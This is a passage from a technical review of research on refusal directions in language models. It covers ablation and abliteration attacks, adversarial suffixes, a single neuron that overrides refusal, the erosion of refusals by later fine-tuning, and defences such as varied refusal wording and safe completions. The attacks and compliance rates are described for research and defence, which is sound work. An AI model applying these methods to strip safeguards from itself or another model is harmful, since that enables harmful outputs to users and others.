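They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence, which two directions meet if ablating either one leaves the cosine between the other and the activations unchanged at every layer studied. They found several refusal directions that were representationally independent of the difference of means and of one another. Directions found later in the search tended to be weaker, but they still suppressed refusal much better than random vectors did. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together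 suppressed more refusals, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the difference of means. Combining differences of means from several layers gave no such improvement.

Prompts can affect at least one of these directions. The team trained adversarial suffixes to reduce the first independent direction in the model's activations. The suffixes jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction did.

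These results make a single mechanism less likely, but the search has two weaknesses. The team trained all the directions to produce the same target replies, which they had generated with the difference of means, and they acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms. The search also rewarded large effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, showed how that can mislead. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the activations for two inputs, $w$ the output's sensitivity to the activation and $P$ the operation that keeps only the part of $\Delta$ along the learned direction. To a first approximation, copying the whole activation changes the output by

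$$w^\top\Delta = w^\top P\Delta + w^\top (I-P)\Delta .$$

On a sentiment task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that copying only the part of an activation along one learned direction changed the output three times as much as copying the whole activation. This can happen only if the rest of the activation counteracts that effect, and training that rewards larger effects favours such directions. Across the models they tested, training the direction to match the effect of the whole activation removed most of the excess. They did not study refusal, but their result suggests caution about any direction found by maximizing its effect. Changing such a direction may disrupt refusal effectively even if the direction is not part of the model's normal mechanism for refusing.

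### Is removing several directions better than removing one?

In *SOM Directions Are Better than One*, Piras, Mura and colleagues (2026) fitted a grid of reference points to the activations from harmful requests, then subtracted the mean activation for harmless requests from each point to get a set of related candidate directions. An automated search tried many combinations of these directions and kept the most effective sets of two to seven. The table shows the percentage of HarmBench requests each model complied with.

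| Model | One direction (difference of means) | Best two found | Best result with two to seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 | 8 | 59 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 82 | 88 |
| Qwen 7B | 81 | 84 | 88 |
| Qwen 14B | 75 | 75 | 92 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 88 | 89 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78 | 89 | 96 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 93 | 96 |
| Mistral 7B with an added defence | 5 | 16 | 26 |

Removing several directions worked better than removing one in every model, but the single direction was not chosen through a comparable search, so some of the gain may come from choosing better vectors rather than from using more of them. The single-direction baseline may also have been weak, since Piras and colleagues could not reproduce the 22.6% result that Arditi and colleagues had reported for Llama 2 7B. In five of the eight models, removing two directions came within seven points of the best result. Llama 2 7B is the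 clearest case for needing many directions, as compliance rose steadily from 8% with two removed to 59% with seven.

The directions that Piras and colleagues found were often closely aligned with one another and with the difference of means. Removing several of them therefore removes a shared component and some of the variation around it, rather than disabling several independent mechanisms.

In Llama 2 7B, removing seven directions reduced the average distance between harmful prompts and their mean from 5.85 to 1.25. It also reduced the distance between the harmful and harmless means from 8.82 to 2.18. The team interpreted the first drop as compression of the harmful cluster, but the ratio of the first distance to the second fell only from 0.66 to 0.57, so most of the drop came from the whole arrangement shrinking.

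*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) studied Qwen3 models, which reason before they answer, and one Qwen2.5 model, which doesn't. Its method trains a nonlinear classifier to separate harmful from harmless activations, then finds the directions along which the classifier's output changes fastest. Compliance with harmful requests, in per cent, was as follows:

| Model | Difference of means | One direction from the classifier | Three | Five |
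|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65 | 77 | 75 | 96 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 80 | 73 | 72 | 94 |
| Qwen3 4B | 51 | 52 | 83 | 92 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 20 | 62 | 73 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6 | 6 | 17 | 19 |

Ablating one direction removed most refusals in the smallest Qwen3 model but few in the two largest. Ablating up to ten random directions didn't change refusal rates in those two, so general damage to the models doesn't explain the lost refusals. Ablating five directions still left the 14-billion-parameter model refusing most requests. Either its refusals depend on more directions or the method did not find the right ones.

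When Winninger added the directions to harmless prompts in Qwen3 8B, only the first reliably caused refusal. The second did so for some prompts but soon made the output nonsensical, and the others had little or no effect. The formula for ablation implies that a direction that doesn't change the refusal score when added shouldn't change it much when removed. The later directions may therefore work less directly, for example by carrying information that the model needs to recognise a harmful request. Winninger also acknowledges that the implementation may contain a mistake.

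In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe supporting directions of this kind. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct extra training to refuse jailbreaks and fitted a linear map from its old activations to its new ones. With supervised fine-tuning, one direction accounted for nearly all of the change in the first ten layers. The number of important directions peaked around layer 20 and fell back to one in the final layer. With DPO, the number kept rising until the final layer.

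The strongest direction predicted whether the model would refuse. Smaller directions responded to features of jailbreaks, such as role-play and hypothetical stories, and some strengthened the main direction in later layers. Deleting the words that triggered these smaller directions made refusal less likely. Several directions can therefore influence refusal by affecting the one that mostly determines it. However, the model had already had safety training, so the counts describe what the extra training changed rather than everything that controls refusal.

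### When matching the topics removes the effect

Multi-direction results also depend on the harmless prompts used for comparison. Petrov (2026), in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, extracted directions for several categories of harm in Qwen 3.5 2B. When the harmless prompts were a random sample from a general collection, ablation at any one of six layers stopped all ten refusals in the test. When they covered the same subjects as the harmful prompts, ablation never stopped more than one. The failure of matched prompts is surprising because matching should separate the refusal direction from differences in topic.

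Petrov argues that without the difference in topic, the remaining vector is too short for its removal to affect the model. This can't be right for standard directional ablation, which first rescales the direction to length 1, so a short vector removes as much as a long one with the same direction. Length could matter indirectly, because sampling noise distorts the direction of a small difference more. But on separate pairs of refused and answered prompts, the matched directions captured 60% of the refusal-related difference, compared with 69% for the unmatched ones. That gap seems too small to explain a nearly total failure.

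Winninger also used matched pairs, such as a request to hack a government database and a request to secure one, and found directions that worked well in several models, so topic matching doesn't always fail. Petrov tested one small model, and most of its layers use a different form of attention from standard transformers. The failure may therefore be specific to that model or to the extraction method.

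### Can a single neuron control refusal?

Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026), in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, looked for control at a finer scale. Inside an MLP, each neuron computes a number $h_i$ and adds that multiple of a fixed vector $u_i$ to the residual stream:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i h_i(x)\,u_i .$$

Researchers forced one neuron to a constant value in each of seven Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. The models then complied with an average of 91.7% of the requests in JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests. Ablating the refusal direction at every layer instead resulted in 93.1% compliance. Fixing the neuron lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by an average of 8.8 points. Adjusting the intervention to each prompt lowered them by only 0.6 points, with 90.4% compliance.

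Refusal may normally depend on many neurons, even though changing one can override it. In every model, the most effective value had the opposite sign from the neuron's usual value on harmful prompts and was several times larger in magnitude. Forcing $h_i$ to a value $m$ adds $(m-h_i)\,u_i$ to the residual stream, so the intervention is a strong push along a fixed direction, closer to steering than to ablation. Such a push could overpower a refusal signal that many other neurons produce. In Qwen3-14B, Kazemi and colleagues found three neurons that could each override refusal alone. The experiment shows that changing a very small part of the network is enough to override refusal, which matters for security however widely the normal decision is spread.

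The neurons carry information about harm in ordinary use. On XSTest, which includes harmless prompts with alarming words, the neuron in Llama 3.1 8B distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.969, compared with 0.975 for a dedicated safety classifier. In the four Qwen3 models with public base versions, the same neurons already largely separated harmful from harmless prompts before chat training. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that safety training connects an existing signal to refusal instead of creating a new one. On ordinary text, though, many of the neurons respond most to something narrower than harm in general, such as sexual or age-restricted material in four of the Qwen3 models.

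Their comparison with ablation also casts doubt on Winninger's finding that ablating one direction fails in larger models. The average over seven models was 93.1%, so none can have scored below about 52%, even if the other six scored 100%. The seven include Qwen3 8B and 14B, for which Winninger reported 7% and 6% after ablating the difference of means.

The most obvious difference between the studies is that Kazemi and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning, while Winninger let models reason at length before answering. A model that reasons has more chances to reconsider a request, so it might still refuse after one direction is removed. But the studies also differed in their prompts, their judges and how they chose the layer for the direction, a step that Winninger calls extremely basic. Running the same ablation on one model with reasoning on and off would show whether reasoning explains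 the different results.

### Does it matter why the model refuses?

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) proposed a definition that makes such counts easier to compare. A behaviour's steering dimensionality is the smallest number of directions beyond which using more gives little further control, both when researchers add the directions and when they ablate them. They tested sets of one, two, three and five directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

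In both models, a single direction was enough to control refusal of harmful requests, and more than one direction worked. Three extraction methods gave different directions with similar control in Qwen, and two of them did in Llama. The third, principal component analysis, failed in Llama, possibly because it subtracts the average difference between harmful and harmless activations before it looks for the main directions of variation. This discards the shift that defines the usual refusal direction.

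However, even five directions did not control refusals when the team instructed the models to refuse every request, including harmless ones such as a question about nuclear fission and fusion. Ablation had little effect in Llama and often made Qwen's replies incoherent. Directions extracted from harmful requests also did little to stop these refusals.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues conclude that refusal in general has a richer geometry than refusal of harmful requests. But their five directions for general refusal may have failed because of where they were extracted. The team took them from activations at the end of completed replies, but whatever makes the model refuse has to happen before the reply begins. For harmful requests, they used activations at the end of the prompt. The failure therefore doesn't prove that general refusal needs more than five directions.

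Instructions might also explain why Llama 2 kept refusing under its default system prompt after Arditi and colleagues removed its refusal direction. But when Wang, Miehling and colleagues gave two newer models harmful requests along with an instruction to decline them, removing one direction still stopped most refusals. A safety instruction alone doesn't seem to give these models a separate mechanism for refusing.

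## Does repeating the same refusal wording cause the compression?

Most refusals start the same way, and Labunets argues that this repetition is one reason refusal occupies so few dimensions. If every refusal in the training data opens with the same word, each example pushes the model's activations partly in the same direction. Together, these pushes create one dominant direction, which an attacker can remove. More varied openings should therefore make refusals harder to remove.

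### The gradient from a refusal's first token

The argument starts at the last layer. Let $h$ be the activation there and $w_k$ the output vector for token $k$, so that the token's score is $w_k^\top h$ (plus a constant). If a refusal's first token is $r$, training reduces

$$\ell = -\log p_r = -w_r^\top h + \log\sum_k \exp(w_k^\top h).$$

Differentiating the first term with respect to $h$ gives $-w_r$. Differentiating the second gives an average of all the output vectors, weighted by the probabilities that the model currently assigns to the tokens:

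$$g = \sum_k p_k w_k - w_r .$$

Training reduces the loss by stepping against the gradient, so it tends to move $h$ towards $w_r$ and away from the tokens that the model currently predicts.

Suppose the refusals to two requests both begin with "I", but the model would begin its replies with "Sure" and "Here". The gradients are $w_{\text{Sure}} - w_{\text{I}}$ and $w_{\text{Here}} - w_{\text{I}}$. If the output vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the two gradients have a cosine of 0.5, entirely because they share $-w_{\text{I}}$. If the second refusal began with "Sorry" instead, the cosine would be zero.

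### How varied are the openings?

Labunets measures the variety of openings with a matrix $E$ that has one row per refusal and one column per vocabulary token. Each row has a 1 in the column of the refusal's first token and zeros elsewhere. Let $c_k$ be the number of refusals that begin with token $k$. Two different columns never have a 1 in the same row, so $E^\top E$ is diagonal and its entries are the counts $c_k$. These are the squared singular values of $E$. They add up to the number of refusals $N$, which gives

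$$\mathrm{sr}(E) = \frac{N}{\max_k c_k} = \frac{1}{\max_k f_k},$$

where $f_k = c_k/N$ is the share of refusals that begin with token $k$.

If 72 out of 80 refusals have the same opening, the stable rank is 80/72, or 1.11. It stays at 1.11 whether the other eight refusals share a second opening or all begin differently, because only the count of the most common opening matters. If eight openings are used 10 times each, the stable rank is 80/10, or 8. Zhang and colleagues collected replies to harmful instructions from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and half of the replies shared an opening, so the stable rank of their first tokens was at most 2.

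Varied refusal openings don't guarantee varied gradients, because each gradient also depends on what the model was about to write. The table shows this for 80 examples, assuming perpendicular output vectors of equal length and a model that is certain of a wrong token.

| The model's predictions | Refusal openings | Stable rank of openings | Stable rank of gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same token every time | One | 1 | 1 |
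| The same token every time | Eight, equally common | 8 | 1.8 |
| A different token every time | One | 1 | 2.0 |
| A different token every time | Eight, equally common | 8 | 14.5 |

When the model predicts the same token every time, the gradients share that token's output vector even if the refusals have nothing in common. With $m$ equally common openings, the stable rank of the gradients is $2m/(m+1)$, which is always below 2.

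Labunets saw this kind of limit in OLMo 2 1B Instruct, using 80 harmful prompts that the model refuses with a reply beginning "I". Labunets paired each prompt with a refusal from a pool of 1 to 16, each beginning with a different token, and computed the gradients without changing the model's weights. The stable rank of the last layer's gradients rose as the pool grew but soon levelled off.

The gradients varied more in the middle of the network. Their stable rank was 1.9 to 2.5 times as high at layer 7 as at layer 15, the last layer. Labunets also proves a limit on how much stable rank can change between layers. If the same matrix converted every example's gradient at one layer into its gradient at another, the stable rank could change by at most a factor of $\kappa^2$, where $\kappa$ is the matrix's largest singular value divided by its smallest. In a real transformer, the matrix differs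 from prompt to prompt. The best single map that Labunets fitted using 20 directions left an error 59% as large as the gradients. Its $\kappa$ was about 15, which would allow the stable rank to change by a factor of more than 200. The theorem therefore gives little information about how much of the variety in openings reaches the middle layers, so the case depends on the measurements.

### Do training updates match the refusal direction?

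Training changes a model's activations by changing its weights, so an activation's actual movement can differ from its gradient. To measure this movement, Labunets took one tiny training step on the first token of a single reply, recorded how the activations changed, and restored the weights. The prompts came from seven sets of requests, and the target replies were the model's own refusals, its replies after ablation, or random English words.

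Updates towards refusal moved the activations along the refusal direction, and updates towards the other replies moved them the opposite way. This pattern was clear at layer 7, one of the layers whose direction works best for ablation, and weaker at the last layer. For refusals, the updates and the activations had similar stable ranks, both about 1 to 3 out of a possible 60. But at layer 7, the strongest axis of the updates only partly matched the refusal direction, with an average cosine of 0.56. The other directions in which the updates varied depended more on the set of prompts than on whether the target was a refusal.

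These measurements come from a finished chat model, which makes it hard to tell cause from effect. If a model already refuses through one direction, strengthening that direction is an easy way to make refusal more likely, whatever created it. The updates would then match the refusal direction even if repeated wording had not helped create it. A better test would compute the updates in the base model and check whether they predict the direction that appears after fine-tuning.

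The released OLMo checkpoints also show that stable rank isn't the only thing that affects vulnerability. The refusal direction appeared with supervised fine-tuning and hardly turned during later preference training and reinforcement learning. Its length and the stable rank of the refusal activations also changed little. Yet ablation removed substantially more refusals from the later models than from the supervised one.

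### What happens when the openings vary?

Labunets first looked for a link between the variety of refusal openings and vulnerability without training a model. Labunets picked nine groups of 80 prompts that the model already refused from a public dataset of harmful prompts with written refusals. The written refusals in the least varied group all began with the same token, while those in the most varied group had 16 distinct first tokens. Groups with more distinct openings had refusal activations of higher stable rank. After ablation, the model's replies to these groups were also less harmful than its replies to the other groups, although ablation lowered their refusal rate almost as much.

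The wording of the written refusals can't have caused these differences during the experiment, because the model's weights stayed fixed and only the prompts differed. Requests with unusual refusals may also vary more in subject and phrasing, which would spread out their activations and make any single direction fit them less well. The model's own refusals to these prompts varied much less than the written ones.

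The fine-tuning experiment avoids this problem by keeping the prompts the same. Labunets trained OLMo 2 1B Instruct to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions that it normally answers. The refusals in the five versions of the training data used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings, each equally often. A model that refuses more often can also lose more refusals, so Labunets compared the earliest checkpoint from each run that refused at least 60% of the questions.

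More openings led to a higher stable rank, especially in the middle and late layers, and to fewer refusals being removed when the refusal direction was ablated. Labunets also followed two of the runs through training. Ablation lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points with eight openings and at most 37.5 with sixteen, a difference of seven refusals on 40 questions. In both runs, ablation became less effective as training continued, although the openings stayed the same, so the amount of training also matters.

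### Why might varied openings help?

An idealized case shows how much varied openings could help. Suppose each of $m$ equally common openings had its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. The refusal direction would be their average, and ablating it would leave $1 - 1/m$ of each activation's length along its own direction. With eight openings, seven-eighths would remain. Real refusals evidently have more in common than these perpendicular directions, since ablation could still lower the refusal rate by 37.5 percentage points with sixteen openings.

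Even in the ideal case, an attacker could remove eight directions instead of one. Labunets tested only single directions, and the Llama 2 results from Piras and colleagues show how much an attacker can gain by removing several. Varied openings may therefore stop an attack that removes one direction but not one that removes several.

The benefit might also shrink in a larger training set. Suppose that each request gets its opening at random and that $q_k$ is the share of refusals that begin with token $k$. Averaged over the possible openings, the gradient for request $i$ is

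$$\bar g_i = \sum_k (p_{i,k} - q_k)\,w_k ,$$

where $p_{i,k}$ is the probability that the model gives to token $k$. Every request now pulls towards the same mixture of openings, just as every request would pull towards "I" if all refusals began with it. A model can learn that mixture without telling the requests apart, since the information floor is zero when the opening doesn't depend on the request. With only 40 questions, each paired with a fixed refusal, a model can instead memorize which opening belongs to which question, and this requires different activations. Among thousands of refusals, varied openings may spread the activations only if the wording depends on the request.

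A higher stable rank could also come from a weaker shift rather than more directions. Openings that pull in different directions partly cancel, which would leave the refused questions closer to the harmless mean. In the earlier 100-dimensional example, reducing the shift from 5 units to 4 raises the stable rank from 4.8 to 6.8 with the same scatter. Labunets acknowledges that stable rank doesn't measure the strength of the refusal signal. Comparing models with similar refusal rates helps, but two models can refuse equally often by different margins.

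OLMo 2 1B Instruct had also learned to refuse before the experiment began. A familiar opening such as "I" could connect the chemistry questions to its existing refusal mechanism, while unfamiliar openings might require a new one. The number of openings would then matter less than how familiar they were. Training one model on a single unfamiliar opening would help separate the effect of number from that of familiarity.

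Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained models that could provide a cleaner test. They fine-tuned four base models on 256 safety examples mixed with 1,024 ordinary ones. Some versions learned refusals that open with a standard statement, others learned only the explanation that follows it, and one learned the same explanations with 15 different opening statements. In Llama-3.1-8B, including the standard statement made the first token of replies to harmful prompts more predictable. Kim and Kim studied how often the models refuse harmless requests, but not the geometry of refusal. Measuring stable rank and the effect of ablation in these models would test Labunets's explanation without interference from earlier refusal training.

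Some evidence suggests that the refusal direction represents more than a particular first word. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work showing that refusal directions transfer across languages. A German refusal doesn't begin with the English word "I", so a direction that works in both languages must represent something more general. Repeated English wording could still have helped create that direction if the model uses similar activations for the same meaning in different languages.

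### Refusals that begin with the topic

The closest independent test changed much more than the first word of the refusal. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that short, formulaic refusals concentrate the refusal signal. They used GPT-4o to write longer refusals for 4,289 harmful prompts. Each gives a neutral overview of the topic, then refuses, then gives an ethical reason. For example, a refusal to help with phishing starts by explaining what email spoofing is. The opening therefore varies with the request, as it should to keep the activations spread out.

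The team fine-tuned three chat models on these refusals and 5,711 ordinary examples. They then applied abliteration, which edits a model's weights so it can no longer write the refusal direction into the residual stream. For each model, they tried the candidate directions one at a time and kept the one that removed the most refusals while leaving at least 70% of replies coherent. The table shows the percentage of 550 harmful questions that each model refused.

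| Model | Original, before | Original, after | Longer refusals, before | Longer refusals, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100 | 21 | 100 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93 | 15 | 100 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 94 | 14 | 100 | 97 |

This is a far larger effect than Labunets found, and it appears in models from two families. But the models with longer refusals had also received extra training to refuse thousands of harmful prompts, which the original models had not, and this could explain some of the protection. A fair comparison would train another copy of each model on the same prompts with short refusals.

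The refusal scores may also overstate how often the new models refuse. The judge classified replies as safe or unsafe, so a reply that gave the harmless overview but never went on to refuse could count as a refusal. Abliteration also did more damage to these models. In Llama 2, only 89% of replies remained coherent. In the smallest Qwen model, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, almost doubled from 27 to 50.

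Abu Shairah and colleagues attribute the protection to a more widely distributed refusal signal, but their evidence is the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. Abliteration reduced this distance by 38% in the original Qwen2.5 1.5B and by 13% in the version with longer refusals. Llama 2 fits the explanation less well, because a larger distance was not enough to preserve refusal. After abliteration, the averages were 83 units apart in the original model and 61 in the version with longer refusals, yet the original answered most harmful questions and the other version refused nearly all of them.

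The timing of the refusal might matter more than the number of directions. In a standard model, whether the response opens with a refusal has to be settled by the end of the prompt, where the direction is measured. In a model that starts with an overview, the refusal can be settled several sentences later, and it might then depend on a signal that isn't visible in the prompt's activations. Comparing stable ranks from the prompt with those from just before the refusal sentence would help to distinguish the two explanations. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, note that the defence has been tested only against attacks that use a difference of means.

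### Does the training objective matter too?

Features of training other than wording also shape the refusal direction. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) fine-tuned the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with written reasoning added before each decision to answer or refuse, and ORPO, a form of preference training.

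In all three models, each method produced a different refusal direction. The directions from supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the one from training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the gap between the means for harmful and harmless requests peaked sharply in the later layers after supervised fine-tuning or ORPO, but grew gradually from layer to layer after training with reasoning.

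The difference with reasoning is what we'd expect if wording matters, because the model writes its reasoning before it refuses. The difference between supervised fine-tuning and ORPO suggests that the training objective matters, although the ORPO runs also used a smaller and differently built dataset. Nguyen and colleagues compared the angles and lengths of the directions, not their stable ranks, so we can't tell which method compresses refusal most. Labunets's derivation doesn't settle this either, because it covers only supervised training on written refusals.

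### From hard refusals to safe completions

Some developers have stopped training models to give the same short refusal to every harmful request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI changed its training for GPT-5. OpenAI had trained its earlier model o3 to either answer a request fully or refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. o3 gave full instructions in response to a technical-sounding question about the current and wiring needed to set off a firework charge from a distance, but replied "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" to a blunter request for the same information.

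Safe-completion training judges the reply instead of the request. In the supervised stage, the model learns to choose among a full answer, general guidance without dangerous detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, one model scores each reply for safety, $s$, and another scores it for helpfulness, $h$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

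$$\text{reward} = h \cdot s .$$

A fully dangerous answer has $s = 0$, so it gets no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but has a low $h$. If it scores 0.1 for helpfulness and a refusal with useful alternatives scores 0.6, the refusal with alternatives gets six times the reward. Alternatives are useful only if they fit the request, so this training pushes the model away from giving the same reply to every harmful request.

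Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the replies from the safe-completion version as safe, compared with 87% for the version trained on hard refusals. They found the safe-completion version more helpful 53% of the time and the hard-refusal version more helpful 30% of the time. In automated grading, however, the safe-completion version gave slightly more unsafe replies to openly malicious requests.

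Replies can vary in content and still open with the same word. GPT-5 answered the technical version of the firework question with several specific suggestions, but its answer began with "Sorry". If 72 out of 80 safe completions begin with that word, the stable rank of their first tokens is 1.11, however different the rest of the text is. GPT-5 also reasons before it answers, so the first token it writes after the prompt belongs to its reasoning. Labunets's first-token argument would have to apply separately to the start of the reasoning and the start of the answer.

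A model could also represent the form of a refusal separately from the decision to refuse. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) instructed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to refuse the same harmful requests either in one bare sentence or with an explanation and a safe alternative. They took the difference between the average activations in the two conditions and removed the part along the refusal direction. Adding the remainder and the refusal direction while the models replied made them offer more constructive alternatives. Some of the difference probably reflects the instructions themselves, since the activations came from the end of the prompt. Still, safe-completion training could add directions for explanations and alternatives while a single direction still controlled whether the model refuses. The eleven refusal directions that Joad and colleagues studied behaved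 similarly.

No published work appears to compare safe completions with hard refusals on stable rank, within-class spread or the effect of ablation. The nearest result is for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), ablating the direction from the end of the prompt removed only 4% of refusals on new requests. Ablating a direction from the last token of the model's reasoning removed none. Ablating one averaged over all of the reasoning removed 88%, but only because it made the output incoherent.

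Attributing this to safe-completion training would require a comparison with a matched model trained on hard refusals. Reasoning is another possible explanation, as it was for Winninger's results in the larger Qwen3 models. OpenAI's two versions of the o4-mini-like model would allow a direct comparison, but outside researchers would need access to their weights.

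## Are concentrated refusals more easily lost in later fine-tuning?

Developers often fine-tune a chat model again after its safety training, for instance to specialise it in medicine or law. This can weaken its refusals even if the new data is harmless. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct different amounts of extra safety training. Neither copy then complied with any request in a harmful test set. After further training on 100 ordinary instructions, one copy complied with 60% of those requests and the other with 86%. If refusal depends on a few directions, as the ablation experiments suggest, new training may be able to undo refusal by disturbing only those directions.

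### Why would harmless training affect those directions?

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, analysed the problem in terms of weights rather than activations. Let $\Delta$ be the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's $n$ weights. The Fisher information matrix $F$ describes how strongly a small change in each direction alters the model's refusals. If the model starts out refusing as well as it can, the average log-probability of a correct refusal drops by about

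$$\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top F\,\Delta .$$

If $\Delta$ has length $\eta$ and points in a random direction, the expected drop is

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2n}\,\mathrm{tr}(F).$$

The trace is the sum of the sensitivity over all directions, so the expected drop is the same whether that total is concentrated in three directions or spread over three thousand. Concentration therefore doesn't make refusals more fragile on average unless fine-tuning moves the weights along the sensitive directions more than a random change would.

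Springer and colleagues propose a reason why it might. Let $g$ be the gradient of the new task's loss at the start of training. After training for a time $t$, the weights have moved by

$$-t\,g + \tfrac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g + O(t^3).$$

Even if $g$ is perpendicular to the sensitive directions, the second term can bend the path towards them. Early in training, movement along them then grows as $t^2$ and the damage to refusals as $t^4$, so doubling the time multiplies the damage by 16. But the proof assumes this bending, which the team did not measure because it would take too much computation.

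A simpler score, $\Delta^\top F\Delta$, was calculated from the weight changes that seven datasets produced in two small models. With full fine-tuning, the score mostly separated the datasets that did the most damage from the others. It showed no clear relation to harm with LoRA, a method that uses fewer computing resources by training small add-on matrices and leaving the original weights fixed.

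### Three guard models

In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues propose that guard models, which screen requests for another model, are especially fragile because their narrow job concentrates safety in a few directions. They fine-tuned three guard models with a form of LoRA on 2,000 harmless examples from Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions.

Before fine-tuning, they computed a "safety subspace" of 32 directions from each model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. If $h$ and $h'$ are the activations for a prompt before and after fine-tuning, and the columns of $U$ are the 32 directions, the share of the change inside the subspace is

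$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{Ave}\lVert U^\top(h'-h)\rVert}{\operatorname{Ave}\lVert h'-h\rVert}.$$

They also measured class separation, the distance between the harmful and harmless means divided by the sum of the two groups' average spreads. Most cells in the table give values for the original model, the model after ordinary fine-tuning, and the model after fine-tuning with a protective penalty. The last column has no value for the original model.

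| Guard model | Refusals (%) | Class separation | Distance between means | Change inside the subspace (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 85 → 0 → 75 | 0.68 → 0.00 → 0.55 | 12.2 → 0.0 → 11.4 | 77 → 56 |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 5 → 15 → 25 | 0.62 → 0.47 → 0.54 | 12.3 → 10.0 → 11.3 | 51 → 44 |
| WildGuard | 35 → 5 → 20 | 0.97 → 1.01 → 1.08 | 11.0 → 7.9 → 8.6 | 65 → 64 |

Hossain and colleagues conclude that the collapse is more or less severe depending on how concentrated a model's safety representations are. The order of the three models is consistent with this, since Granite Guardian had the largest share of change inside the subspace and lost the most refusals. But that share, $\rho$, can only be calculated after fine-tuning, and the size of the subspace doesn't distinguish the models because it is always 32 directions. Hossain and colleagues inferred that Granite Guardian's safety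 was concentrated from the same damage they used concentration to explain.

The subspace isn't specific to safety either. Apart from the difference between the harmful and harmless means, it mostly describes how prompts vary within each group. There were only 38 distinct harmful prompts and 20 distinct harmless ones, so the activations can vary in at most 57 dimensions. The 32 strongest of these probably capture most of the differences among the prompts, whether or not those differences relate to safety.

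After fine-tuning, Granite Guardian's class separation, the distance between its means and the similarity of its activations to the original ones were all 0.00. The formulas would give these values if every activation had become zero, perhaps through a numerical failure. In that case, $h'-h$ is $-h$, and the 77% describes the original activations rather than where fine-tuning damaged the model. None of the model's replies to harmful prompts refused or complied, which also suggests that it had broken down more generally.

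The refusal rates come from only 20 harmful prompts, with replies scored by keywords. Granite Guardian's drop from 17 refusals to none is too large to be chance. WildGuard's drop from seven to one is less certain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap, at about 15 to 59% before fine-tuning and 0 to 25% after. LlamaGuard-3's refusals rose from one to three. A guard model's normal output is a verdict such as "unsafe", so counting refusals may not measure how well it works. The keyword test classified 90% of the original LlamaGuard-3's replies as neither refusing nor complying.

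In a larger test on four sets of harmful prompts, WildGuard's attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1%, which supports the conclusion that it became less safe. Yet its class separation increased slightly. The means moved closer together, but the combined spread of the two groups fell proportionally more, by about 31% (calculated by dividing the distance between the means by the separation). Hossain and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning disrupted how the model uses the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts, not the distinction itself.

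The protective penalty, Fisher-Weighted Safety Subspace Regularization, discourages activations from moving within the safety subspace during fine-tuning. It gives more weight to directions with larger activations and becomes stronger when the new task's gradient conflicts with its own. With the penalty, Granite Guardian kept most of its refusals, and WildGuard's attack success rate fell to 3.6%, lower than the original model's. The penalty clearly helped, but it may have worked by keeping the models close to their original state in general. Applying the same penalty to 32 random directions would show whether the choice of subspace matters.

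### Does concentration measured beforehand predict fragility?

Guo and colleagues measured concentration before the harmless fine-tuning by comparing the Fisher matrix for refusals with the one for answers to science questions, using 100 examples of each. The strongest direction in each block of weights accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science. Refusal was also more fragile. In Llama, fine-tuning on the 100 ordinary instructions lowered accuracy on the science questions only from 91% to 77%.

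This fits the idea that concentration causes fragility, but it compares only two skills, which differ in many other ways. The concentration may also come from the repetitive wording of refusals.

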